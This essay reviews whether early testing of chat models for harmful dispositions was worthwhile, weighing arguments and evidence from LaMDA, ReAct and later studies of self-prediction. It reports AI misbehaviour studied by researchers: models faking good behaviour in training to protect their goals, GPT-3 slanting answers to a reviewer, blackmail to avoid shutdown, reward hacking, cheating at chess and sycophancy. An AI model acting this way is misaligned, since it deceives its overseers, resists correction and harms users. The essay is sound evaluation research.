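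The agents of 2022 pursued goals that people gave them, though not very well. In ALFWorld, where a task could take more than 50 steps, PaLM used its thoughts to keep track of which parts remained, and without them it often lost its place. But Yao and colleagues found that the model frequently got stuck repeating the same thought and action instead of trying another method. In a sample of 50 wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions, 47% were reasoning errors, a category that included these loops.

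Thoppilan and colleagues gave LaMDA two roles, Mount Everest and a music recommender, and had crowdworkers talk to it. Other workers then judged whether each reply looked like something an agent in that role would say. The researchers ran the same test on the underlying language model, which had not been trained on human ratings.

| System | Replies in role | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA as Everest | 91% | 65% |
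| Plain model as Everest | 85% | 18% |
| LaMDA as music recommender | 89% | 57% |
| Plain model as music recommender | 84% | 31% |

The Everest role came from a single greeting at the start of the conversation, in which the model introduced itself as the mountain. That one sentence was enough to shape more than four in five of the replies that followed, and the plain model kept to the role almost as well as LaMDA. The four systems produced 600 turns in total. If each produced about 150, the gaps of five or six points in the first column could be due to chance, but the gaps in helpfulness are too large for that.

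These figures are for single replies. If slips were independent, a system that stayed in role in 91% of replies would get through ten replies without a slip only about 39% of the time. While playing Mount Everest, LaMDA sometimes referred to the mountain in the third person. Thoppilan and colleagues suggested that one greeting was too little to stop it from falling back on its training text, which mostly shows people talking as people.

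Playing a role also falls short of having a goal. The researchers chose the role, nothing in the conversation made it hard to keep, and no test checked whether it lasted into a new conversation. Staying in role did not make a reply harmless. When a user politely asked the plain model, playing Everest, how tall it was, it insulted them by replying that they were probably not worthy of such information yet. The consistency scores show that a few words of text could give a model a stable manner for the length of a chat, which matters to anyone worried about what else those words might set off. They don't show whether training had given LaMDA an aim of its own.

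### Which absences were real

| Claimed absence | Released chat products | Laboratory systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | True of most, but BlenderBot 3 could search the internet and buyers of access to GPT-3 could build their own loops | False by December 2021, although the tools of WebGPT and LaMDA could only fetch information |
| Lasting memory | True of most between conversations, with BlenderBot 3 again an exception | True of WebGPT and ReAct between tasks, by design |
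| Goals of their own | Unknown | Unknown, although models followed goals and roles that people assigned |

For ordinary users in 2022, the lack of tools is the strongest of the three claims, because their chatbots could usually only reply. The claim poorly describes what developers had in their laboratories, and a developer that already gave a model a browser could have tested what the model did with it. Memory depended on the software around the model, so someone could add it by saving a file.

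The claim that the models lacked goals is weaker than the claims about tools and memory because it was an assumption. WebGPT, LaMDA and ReAct show that models could pursue goals people gave them, but none of the three projects set out to look for goals that nobody had given them. Because the models were clumsy, there is reason to expect that a search would have found little. For the same reason, finding nothing would have been weak evidence that such goals were absent.

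## The two arguments, premise by premise

Someone who calls a test premature may mean that there was nothing for it to find, that it could not have found what was there, or that the testers had better uses for their time. These claims need different evidence. The first depends only on the models, while the second also depends on the test, since a model may have a tendency that nobody yet knows how to bring out. The third can be true even if an early test would have worked.

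Taken literally, the claim that there was nothing to find is false, because the DeepMind chatbot produced unprovoked insults. It is more plausible for worse harms, in which a model works towards something its users do not want, for instance by misleading them over many messages or resisting being switched off. The arguments for and against early testing matter most for these harms.

### The argument that it was too early

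No author seems to have made the whole argument in print, so this is a reconstruction. Named writers hold some of its premises, but none of the writers discussed here concludes that researchers should have waited. A premise counts as empirical if observation could prove it wrong.

1. A model can do harm only through a channel, meaning some route by which its output affects the world. (True by definition)
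2. In 2021 and 2022 a chat model's only channel was text that a person read. (Empirical)
3. Any harm therefore passed through that person, so it did not start with the model. (An inference)
4. Models that weak could not have shown a harmful disposition even if they had one, so a clean result would have meant little. (Empirical)
5. When the models talked about wanting things, they were imitating their training text, so an alarming result would have meant little either. (Empirical in its first half, an inference in its second)
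6. Harms that users drew out of models were common and easy to measure, so they had the better claim on testers' time. (Partly empirical, partly a judgement about priorities)

### Harm that passes through a person

Harm does need a channel, but some channels are easy to overlook. Crowdworkers' choices between replies helped train the model, so a reply that misled one worker could affect later users who never saw it. Text was the only channel for most chat products of the time, but not for WebGPT. OpenAI's researchers judged the risk from WebGPT very low.

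A harm can come about through the reader's own actions without starting with the reader. Suppose someone asks a chat model whether two medicines are safe to take together and adds that they hope so. The correct answer is no, and the model gives it when asked neutrally. This time it says yes, and the user takes both and falls ill. The harm depended on the user believing the reply and taking the pills, but the user neither asked for a false answer nor wanted one, so the model started the harm.

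Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make a similar point about money. If a model deceives a user into sending real money to a real bank account, it is little comfort to the user that the model was only playing a part.

A human reader does limit the damage, since readers can doubt a reply, check it or ignore it. That protects people well against an odd recipe, but badly against a lie that gives them no reason to check or an insult that does its harm as soon as they read it. The protection also depends on how the model's abilities compare with the reader's. In the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, says he thinks a system much smarter than people could probably escape their control just by producing text for them to read. The chat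 models of 2022 were nowhere near that capable, so the reader was a real safeguard. But the safeguard only reduced how much harm there was to find, and a model can still start a small harm.

### What a clean result would have shown

The premise that weak models cannot show the problem has better support. MIRI argues that many of the ways a superintelligent system could go wrong will not appear on their own in systems too weak to be dangerous, and that a problem that developers suppress in a weak system may return in a stronger one. One such problem is a system behaving well to fool the people training it. Yudkowsky guesses, lacking better information, that this problem comes about halfway through the order in which problems appear, so about half of them would first appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, but this would help only if they foresaw all of them,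 reproduced them in a weaker system, and found remedies that still worked in the stronger one.

Holden Karnofsky calls this the lab mice problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He compares research on the AI systems of the time to studying human medicine with only mice to experiment on. Few of those systems seemed to deceive their supervisors, and he was not sure that they could learn to do so even if someone trained them to.

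A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some harmful disposition. The test never raises a false alarm, and it comes back clean. Let *c* be the catch rate, the chance that the test exposes the disposition in a model that has it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the disposition despite the clean result is

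0.2 × (1 − *c*) / (0.2 × (1 − *c*) + 0.8)

If the test catches 90% of cases, this comes to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2%, so the tester can worry much less. If the test catches only 2% of cases, it comes to 0.196 / 0.996, or 19.7%, barely below the tester's starting estimate of 20%.

Repeating a weak test helps only if its misses are due to chance. If each run had an independent 2% chance of exposing the disposition, 100 runs would expose it 87% of the time, and 100 clean runs would lower the tester's estimate that the model has it to about 3%. But if the test misses the disposition because the model cannot work out what its listener believes, every run will miss it for the same reason.

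So the premise is right about any test with a low catch rate. How low the rates were in 2022 depends on the behaviour. A chat model could not have planned an escape from a laboratory, but it could tell people what they wanted to hear. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe giving GPT-3 a prompt which explained that reviewers would score its answers by whether they thought them correct. The prompt then asked what to answer about the date of the first Moon landing if the reviewer was a conspiracy theorist. GPT-3 chose the answer that nobody had ever landed there. This was a single example and the prompt asked outright, so it is evidence that GPT-3 could adjust its answers to a reviewer, not that it tended to. But if a model can do this, it makes sense to test whether it does so without being asked.

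Catch rates can also fall as models improve. Ngo and colleagues expected models' first deliberate attempts to exploit their supervisors' blind spots to be crude and easy to spot. After penalising those attempts, supervisors would struggle to tell whether later models behaved better or had only become more careful. Cold Takes describes a further problem, which it names after King Lear, whose daughters were loving until he gave up his throne. A test shows how a system behaves while people have power over it, and the behaviour may change when they no longer do. Testers who wait until models are capable of deception may therefore find that the models can already hide it.

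Karnofsky accepts the lab mice problem but does not want researchers to wait. He would like them to build "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology for AI systems that show early versions of a dangerous property. He thinks it would be worth training systems to deceive for this purpose. If such behaviour is going to appear anyway, it is better that it appears while systems can do little damage. A clean result from a weak early model is therefore not reassuring, but the model's weakness is a poor reason to skip the experiments.

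### What an alarming result would have shown

Even if a chat model of 2022 had said something alarming about its own wishes, the cause might have been its training text, which is full of stories, including some about rejected lovers and about computers that turn on people to save themselves. Shanahan and colleagues describe such a model as "role-play all the way down". They argue that, with a suitable prompt, it will carry on such a story in character, and that it has no hidden true voice underneath.

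They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, a wish for survival that appears in one reply may not appear when the reply is regenerated.

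The best evidence for imitation comes from Anthropic's *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). An influence function estimates how much a passage of training text affected the probability of a reply. When the researchers asked an early version of Anthropic's assistant about its goals, it replied that it wanted to become superintelligent, acquire resources and defend itself against threats from humans. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the passages with the most influence on this reply were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. For another reply, in which the assistant said it did not want to be shut down, they were largely science fiction. A model with 810 million parameters had picked up much less. The paper's example of an influential passage for that model, on the question about goals, was a jumble of text about a Minecraft server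 that mentioned gathering resources and defending yourself against hostile players.

The researchers found no near-copies of the replies in the training text, so the larger model was imitating how such machines behave in print rather than repeating sentences. They call their results weak evidence against the alternative that the model had real plans. If a model had learned to plan, the influence might be spread over so many passages that none stood out. Their method also covered only the initial training on text, not the later stage that turns a language model into an assistant.

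Even if the talk was imitation, researchers could still learn something about conduct from it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A model can therefore acquire a lasting disposition by imitation, much as it learns grammar.

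Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise a better objection, about prediction, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare a language model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly may be gentle off stage, so the performance does not predict what the actor will do elsewhere. The comparison is less reassuring for a chat assistant, because users only ever meet the character, and they are still insulted or lied to when the model is playing a part. But it is a good reason not to predict a model's conduct in quite different situations from one alarming scene.

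*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of such a scene. The researchers wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and let the model continue. The opening called for a secret goal, and the model filled in a familiar one, making paperclips, which is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Claude's later training encouraged this goal.

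False alarms like this make a positive result weaker evidence. Suppose, with the same 20% starting estimate, that a test flags half of the models that have the disposition and 30% of those that lack it, because they play along with the prompt or make mistakes. Out of 100 models, 20 have the disposition, and the test flags 10 of them. It also flags 24 of the 80 that lack it. Only 10 of the 34 flagged models have the disposition, so a positive result raises the estimate from 20% to 29%. If the false alarm rate were 1%, the same result would raise it to 93%.

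The 30% is invented, but Summerfield and colleagues give reasons to think that false alarms are a serious problem in later research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. In the well-known case of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, the researcher suggested hiring a worker through TaskRabbit and did the browsing. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the researcher hinted that GPT-4 should lie to the worker.

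Controls are also often missing. In one study, models played chess against a strong program and sometimes cheated by altering the record of the board. OpenAI's o3 tried to do this in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that it cheated. But the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which may only have been bad ones. In other studies, researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, and if it wavers, they report that it resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then learned that another was better. That would make a good control because nobody would find it frightening.

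These examples date from 2023 to 2025, but testers in 2022 would have faced the same problem. A chat model does nothing until someone sends it text, so the tester always supplies part of the cause. Tests therefore need careful design, but they need not be elaborate. Shanahan and colleagues describe a check for deception that needs only conversation. Suppose a model is dishonestly selling a used car, and one buyer does not know the car's age while another does not know its mileage. The model has to mislead each buyer about a different fact, so a tester who plays both in turn will catch the contradiction. Generating the same reply many times also helps, because a model that is making things up will keep changing its story, while an honestly mistaken one will mostly repeat the same error.

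### Whether the effort belonged elsewhere

Red teams in 2022 were finding many slurs, insults and leaked phone numbers, which was a fair reason to start with those. There also seemed to be plenty of time to deal with the more distant danger. Ngo and colleagues cite two surveys of machine learning researchers, whose median estimates for when AI would outperform people at every task were 2061 and 2059.

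They nevertheless argued that postponing the work was unjustified. Developers were improving neural networks much faster than anyone was learning how the networks worked. Larger networks had gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, so other new properties might appear in the same way. And AI might advance quickly from human level to far beyond it. The practical problem came much sooner than the surveys implied. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall that in 2025 models from across the industry would blackmail a user in experimental scenarios to avoid being shut down. They add four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

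Summerfield and colleagues warn against letting high stakes lower the standard of evidence. They think people who weigh results by how frightening they would be if true end up confirming what they already feared. This is good advice about what to believe, but the stakes can still affect what to do next. An estimate of 29% doesn't prove that a model has a dangerous disposition, but it could well justify a second test with better controls. Whether it would have justified taking people off other work in 2022 depends on how much time and money the tests would have taken, which isn't part of any of the six premises.

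### The argument for testing early

The opposing argument is also a reconstruction. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) come closest to making it in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They recommend that developers study weaker models for early warning signs before training a stronger one. They do not discuss whether models that only chat can give such warnings about models that act.

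1. A tool call is text, and the network that writes it is the same one that writes chat replies. (Empirical, and not in dispute)
2. Training leaves tendencies in that network which show up in conversation as well as in tool use. (Empirical)
3. Successive models acquire similar tendencies, because developers train them on similar text and reward them in similar ways. (Empirical)
4. What a passive model does in conversation therefore helps to predict what a later agent will do. (An inference, which observation can check)
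5. Repeated measurements show when a tendency first appeared, and developers cannot easily recover them afterwards. (Empirical)

If all five premises are true, early tests were worth running even though the models could do little harm at the time. They would have produced a baseline measurement to compare later models against.

### Whether conversation and action share a cause

The same network may behave differently in different settings, because a model's output depends on everything in its context, and a record of searches and error messages differs greatly from a friendly chat.

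There is some evidence that a tendency can carry over from one kind of output to another. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the user in the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

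Marks and colleagues explain both results by treating the assistant as a character the language model has learned to simulate. Someone who slips flaws into another person's code is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code moves the character in that direction. Someone who writes flawed code on request is only following instructions. If this explanation is right, the same character produces both chat replies and tool calls, and a tester can learn about it from either. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the explanation is, and in particular whether some of a model's conduct comes from outside the character.

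Anthropic's own experience suggests the opposite. The company's *Teaching Claude Why* says that the training meant to make its Claude 4 models behave well consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. This had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but not for models acting as agents. A technical post of the same name, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), describes the tests, which included the blackmail scenarios of 2025.

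The Claude 4 result gives more reason to doubt a reassuring chat test than a worrying one. A model that behaves well in conversation may have learned to behave well only in conversation. But if a model lies to a friendly user unprompted, its training has left that tendency in place, and there is no obvious reason for it to disappear once the model has tools. The argument for early testing is therefore stronger when it relies on bad results.

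### Whether later models inherit the tendency

Developers usually train a new model on much of the same text as the old one, and Tice and colleagues found that the effects of that text can survive later training. Rewards could also lead a new model to behave like the old one. Ngo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which human feedback was supposed to teach a simulated claw to grab a ball. The program learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing to the people giving the feedback. Ngo and colleagues expected the same problem on a larger scale. If supervisors often reward a model because they wrongly believe it has done well, the model may learn to make people believe it has done well. A new model with no connection to the old one could learn to do this from the same supervisors.

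Developers can also break the link on purpose, as Anthropic did in 2022 when it told crowdworkers not to favour evasive replies. A forecast from an early model is therefore most reliable for faults that nobody has noticed, which are the ones a test could reveal. A useful early warning will often look false afterwards because the developer acted on it.

### Whether early readings forecast later conduct

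Ngo and colleagues made the most detailed forecast of the period. They described a possible route to power-seeking, by which they mean conduct such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown:

1. A model learns facts about its own situation, such as who supervises it and what they can check. It begins to exploit mistakes in its rewards only where it predicts that nobody will notice.
2. It acquires goals in a specific sense. It represents possible outcomes, predicts which plans would lead to which outcomes, and consistently picks plans that lead to the outcomes it favours.
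3. Some of these goals are ones that people would not want, and they extend over long periods and unfamiliar situations.
4. Almost any goal of that breadth is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so the model seeks both.
5. The model behaves well in training because good behaviour wins trust and protects its goals from change. Training then reinforces the unwanted goals along with the good behaviour.

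They acknowledged that nobody had clearly shown the central concepts in existing systems, except as precursors, and that the extent to which networks had goals was an important open question. Their forecast concerned a future system trained by reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer tasks, not a chatbot. But they thought goals might arise even in a language model with no reinforcement learning, since its training text contains so many people pursuing goals. A tester in 2022 could also have measured some of the early steps through conversation alone, by asking models what they knew about their own training or whether they slanted their answers to suit a reviewer, and then asking the next model the same questions.

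Shevlane and colleagues describe how to turn such measurements into a forecast. Developers test earlier models and small experimental ones, look for unwanted traits that grow with model size, and project the trend to the planned model. If the projection is worrying, they can investigate the cause, change the training or build a smaller model. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study already used models of three sizes, so the researchers had most of what they needed to estimate a trend.

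The forecast could still fail if a problem appears only above some level of ability, as MIRI expects of the worst problems, because a trend through weaker models would miss it. Summerfield and colleagues add that nobody knows how capability and propensity are related, and that larger models will not necessarily have more of both.

The record since then offers moderate support. In its account of the 2026 security incidents, Anthropic identified two recurring faults. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company had already described milder forms of both in its model release reports, so a developer could have predicted the kind of trouble, though perhaps not its severity. However, the earlier models were already agents, so this case shows that faults in weaker agents can predict faults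 in stronger ones, but not whether faults in passive chat models can.

### Whether anyone could have dated the onset

To know when a tendency appeared, researchers need to have asked successive models the same question. Kutasov and colleagues state that Claude 4, released in 2025, was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. These assessments can link a change in behaviour to a particular stage of training. No such series of assessments exists for Anthropic's earlier models.

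Starting sooner would have helped only if researchers had kept good records. Summerfield and colleagues use as a warning the attempts by several teams in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took it as evidence of real language, but her trainers had no estimate of how often such a combination would turn up by chance. A collection of striking remarks from the chatbots of 2022 would have the same defect, however early someone had begun it.

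The psychologist Herb Terrace worked differently with a chimpanzee called Nim. He documented every exchange between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. Terrace had hoped to show that Nim could use language, but on the videos he saw that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it, and that Nim mostly produced strings of signs until he got what he wanted. Terrace could correct his early, mistaken interpretation because he had kept the dull exchanges along with the impressive ones.

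## Whether what a model says about itself predicts what it does

A questionnaire would have been the cheapest early test of a chat model, since it takes no tools, no crowdworkers and very little money. A developer could have asked the model whether it would lie to a customer, give in to a user who was wrong, or resist being switched off, then saved the answers and put the same questions to the next model. The test's usefulness depends on how closely a model's answers match its behavior, and researchers published a good deal of evidence about that in 2025 and 2026.

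### Stated and revealed behaviour

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited*. They first asked a model about a general principle, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then gave it a concrete case, such as choosing "she" or "he" for a nurse walking into a room. A model that rejects stereotypes but picks "she" for the nurse and "he" for an engineer has a gap between its stated and revealed preferences. They wrote 23 such general questions and estimated the probability that a model would follow a principle with and without a concrete case. Adding the case shifted that probability by an average of 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

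Choosing in an imagined case still has no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the study by Gu and colleagues in *AI Revealed Preferences*. In their own study, 20 models chose between two tasks and then did the one they chose. Some tasks were just questions, so a passive model could do them. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. The study estimated that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven.

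### How to score a prediction

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in many situations, asked the models to predict their own behavior, and compared the predictions with the measurements.

One of their nine evaluations concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A model answers multiple-choice exam questions, the user insists that a different option is correct, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a right answer. Each exam subject is a separate condition, and the model has to predict the rate for each one.

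The main score is the correlation, *r*, between the predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measurements, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. It does not depend on the overall level, so a model that predicts 10%, 20% and 30% where the measured rates are 40%, 50% and 60% scores 1, although each prediction is 30 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the average error, which is negative when the predictions are too low.

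Chance limits how high the correlation can go. If a model truly gives way 30% of the time in some subject, a test of 20 questions will typically miss that figure by about ten percentage points. Even a perfect predictor would then rank some subjects differently from the test. The noise ceiling is the expected correlation for such a predictor. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it by simulating repeated measurements. They left out 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, either because the measurements were mostly noise or because the model never misbehaved, so there was nothing to rank.

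When the researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in how many of 100 such exchanges it would give way, it answered zero for every subject. Identical answers cannot rank the subjects, so these predictions scored 0. After Llama saw the exact exam questions, its predictions scored +0.20. Using the other models' average rates to predict Llama's behavior, without asking Llama anything, scored +0.37.

### Asking models about themselves

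Blandfort and Pawar tested twelve model configurations from six companies. Six were small or mid-sized models. The others were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering). The evaluations covered conduct such as lying under pressure, exploiting a faulty marking scheme and breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the behaviour of the model they were about.

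| Who answered, and about whom | From a description of the situation | From the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself | +0.10 | +0.35 |

When the models had only a description of the test, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Seeing the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24, but that explains only about 6% of the variation between conditions, and the typical score was about a quarter of the noise ceiling. The models did slightly better when asked about AI agents in general. That difference could be chance, but a model with private knowledge of itself should have done better when asked about itself.

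A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) nearly as well as its own (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them. The best predictor, which involved no questions, was the average measured behaviour of the other models (+0.53).

One reason could be that the models behave alike, which would leave each with little private knowledge about itself. They did behave alike in exam accuracy, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, but not on the airline test, where the figure was close to 97%. A model's own account would have been most useful on the airline test, but its correlation with the model's behavior was +0.01. That correlation is a rough estimate because each model had only seven conditions to rank.

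Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own conduct. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before training.

Working from a description, the models also underestimated their own rates, by 19 percentage points on average. On PropensityBench, which offers agents a forbidden tool under pressure, every model predicted that it would never use the tool, and the underestimate was 42 points. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models' predictions about themselves were 15 points lower than their predictions about AI agents in general. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their predictions about themselves were 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after they saw the test results, so it is weaker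 evidence than the findings they committed to in advance. It is still a good reason not to be reassured when a model says it would never do something.

### When short scenarios predicted better

Blandfort and Pawar also observed the models in stand-in situations. For each condition, GPT-5.5 wrote 25 short scripts from a general description, each with up to five user messages. The model under test went through every script twice, and a grading model judged whether it had misbehaved. Across all nine evaluations, this method predicted behavior poorly, with an average correlation of +0.14.

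The scripts did much better on Anthropic's 2025 scenarios, in which a model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. Their correlation was +0.56, compared with +0.19 for the models' own predictions from a description. Showing GPT-5.5 the real scenarios lowered the scripts' correlation to +0.27. Blandfort and Pawar explain that it copied the format, an email inbox, but seldom recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. When it had only the description, it went straight to the decision.

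The result is encouraging for testing by conversation, because a passive model can take part in a short scripted exchange. But it comes from one of nine evaluations, and the same method scored −0.05 on breaking the airline's rules. Only seven of the twelve entries counted, because the other five never misbehaved in any of the 24 versions of the scenario. Those five may be safe, or they may have recognised the test. Blandfort and Pawar could not check for this evaluation awareness.

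### When stated preferences do predict conduct

The most positive evidence comes from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), by Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked five leading models to choose between every pair of 72 potential donation recipients, and built a ranking from the choices. In separate conversations, they asked which of two recipients a user should give money to, and built a second ranking from the answers. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with rank correlations (which compare only the order) between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

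The gap between this result and the +0.04 in Blandfort and Pawar's study is smaller than it looks, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and a model answers both in words. Slama and colleagues also did not check whether one model's preferences would predict another model's advice, as they would if all five models liked the same recipients. Still, giving advice is something a model does, and a user who asks where to donate may get an answer slanted by preferences that nobody told the model to apply.

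The link was weaker on tasks less like advice. When models were told that a correct answer to a reading question would win money for a recipient, two were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, with one going from 88.9% to 89.5%. A third model leaned the other way. Slama and colleagues found no effect on tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten recipients with five runs per task and could have missed a small effect.

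Models' general descriptions of themselves predicted their advice poorly. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, had 25 models rate their agreement with statements about how they advise people, then gave them realistic dilemmas built from the same statements. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The comparison used only dilemmas on which human judges disagreed, so the models were not just following an obvious right answer.

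A model's choices can be predictable even when it explains them poorly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes such as safety. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones 80% of the time. The attribute that the model named as decisive matched the one the formula identified only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from the formula, which is a reconstruction of how the models chose.

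### Whether a preference works as a motive

A model's stated wish for power would be alarming mainly if the model would act on it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their effort. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used the choices to fit a ranking of outcomes for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of new choices of the same kind, so the preferences were consistent.

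The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the piece won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three judging models compared the two pieces without seeing the promises.

Over 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%. A plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time against a prompt without it, so the models could do better work and the judges could see the difference, which makes the null result more informative than most. Promising to fund something plainly harmful did make the work worse, and those pieces won 40.5% of the time against pieces with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably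 trained models to avoid, so this effect does not depend on a model's own ranking.

*Value Leakage* (2026) points the other way. The researchers gave models an agentic task that led to a donation, and how long a model kept trying depended on who would get the money. Of 850 runs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 106 were still going when the researchers stopped them at 300 turns. Zhou and Ackerman measured the quality of a single piece of writing, while this experiment measured persistence, so both results can be right. Persistence is arguably the better sign of a goal, and researchers cannot measure it in a chat that ends after one reply.

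### How the wording changes the result

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared each ranking with the model's choices in moral dilemmas. At first the models had to pick one of two options. When they could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about values, every model did so at least 48% of the time, and some gave no other answers. Counting only the definite answers raised the rank correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's stated values and its choices from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

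Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas lowered the correlation for many models to zero or below, because too few definite choices remained for a reliable ranking. So a model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers researchers allow.

Rewording a question can also lead a model to admit misconduct it had denied. In a side experiment, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote a question about misconduct in slang and added that models do this all the time. One model that had always denied misconduct now admitted to some in 9 of 23 conditions, and its answers tracked its real behaviour fairly well (about +0.47). The rewording did not work on the other models they tried.

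Researchers also choose whether to question a model and test it in the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they meant to play a card game carefully, and then tested their behaviour. When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged +0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty about confidence, which is similar to the figure for people. A standard personality questionnaire did not predict behaviour.

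When the test took place in a new conversation, only 2 of the 11 models kept a clear link between their questionnaire answers and their conduct. The correlation fell from +0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from +0.67 to +0.53 for honesty. If a model has just written that it will stand by its answers, that sentence is still in its context when the user starts to push back, and it affects what the model does next. Giving a questionnaire just before a test can therefore make a model's conduct match its answers more closely than it otherwise would.

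### What a questionnaire from 2022 would have been worth

If the same pattern held in 2022, answers to a questionnaire would mostly have reflected what was written about AI in the training text. Anthropic's work with influence functions suggests the same, since articles about dangerous AI had the most influence on its assistant's statements about becoming superintelligent. Models may not yet have had the flattering bias. DeepMind's Gopher chatbot told users that it wanted to take over the world, whereas the models of 2026 tend to deny misconduct. Neither kind of answer would have reliably predicted what the model would do.

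This is a stronger argument against questionnaires than against testing early. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the most capable models predicted their own behavior 0.02 better than the smaller ones, with a margin of error from −0.12 to +0.17. A small improvement is possible, but there is no sign that questionnaires would have worked much better if developers had waited for more capable models. Short scripted scenarios were more promising, and DeepMind was already using one model to write test questions for another in early 2022.

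A questionnaire might still have caught a large change between one version of a model and the next. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes an indirect test. The prompt states that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, or the reverse, and the researchers record which language the model uses. Models that training had made broadly harmful answered in the language assigned to harmful agents, and their answers shifted when further training corrected them. This result is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's, because telling a badly altered model from a normal one is easier than predicting which exam subjects will make a normal one give way.

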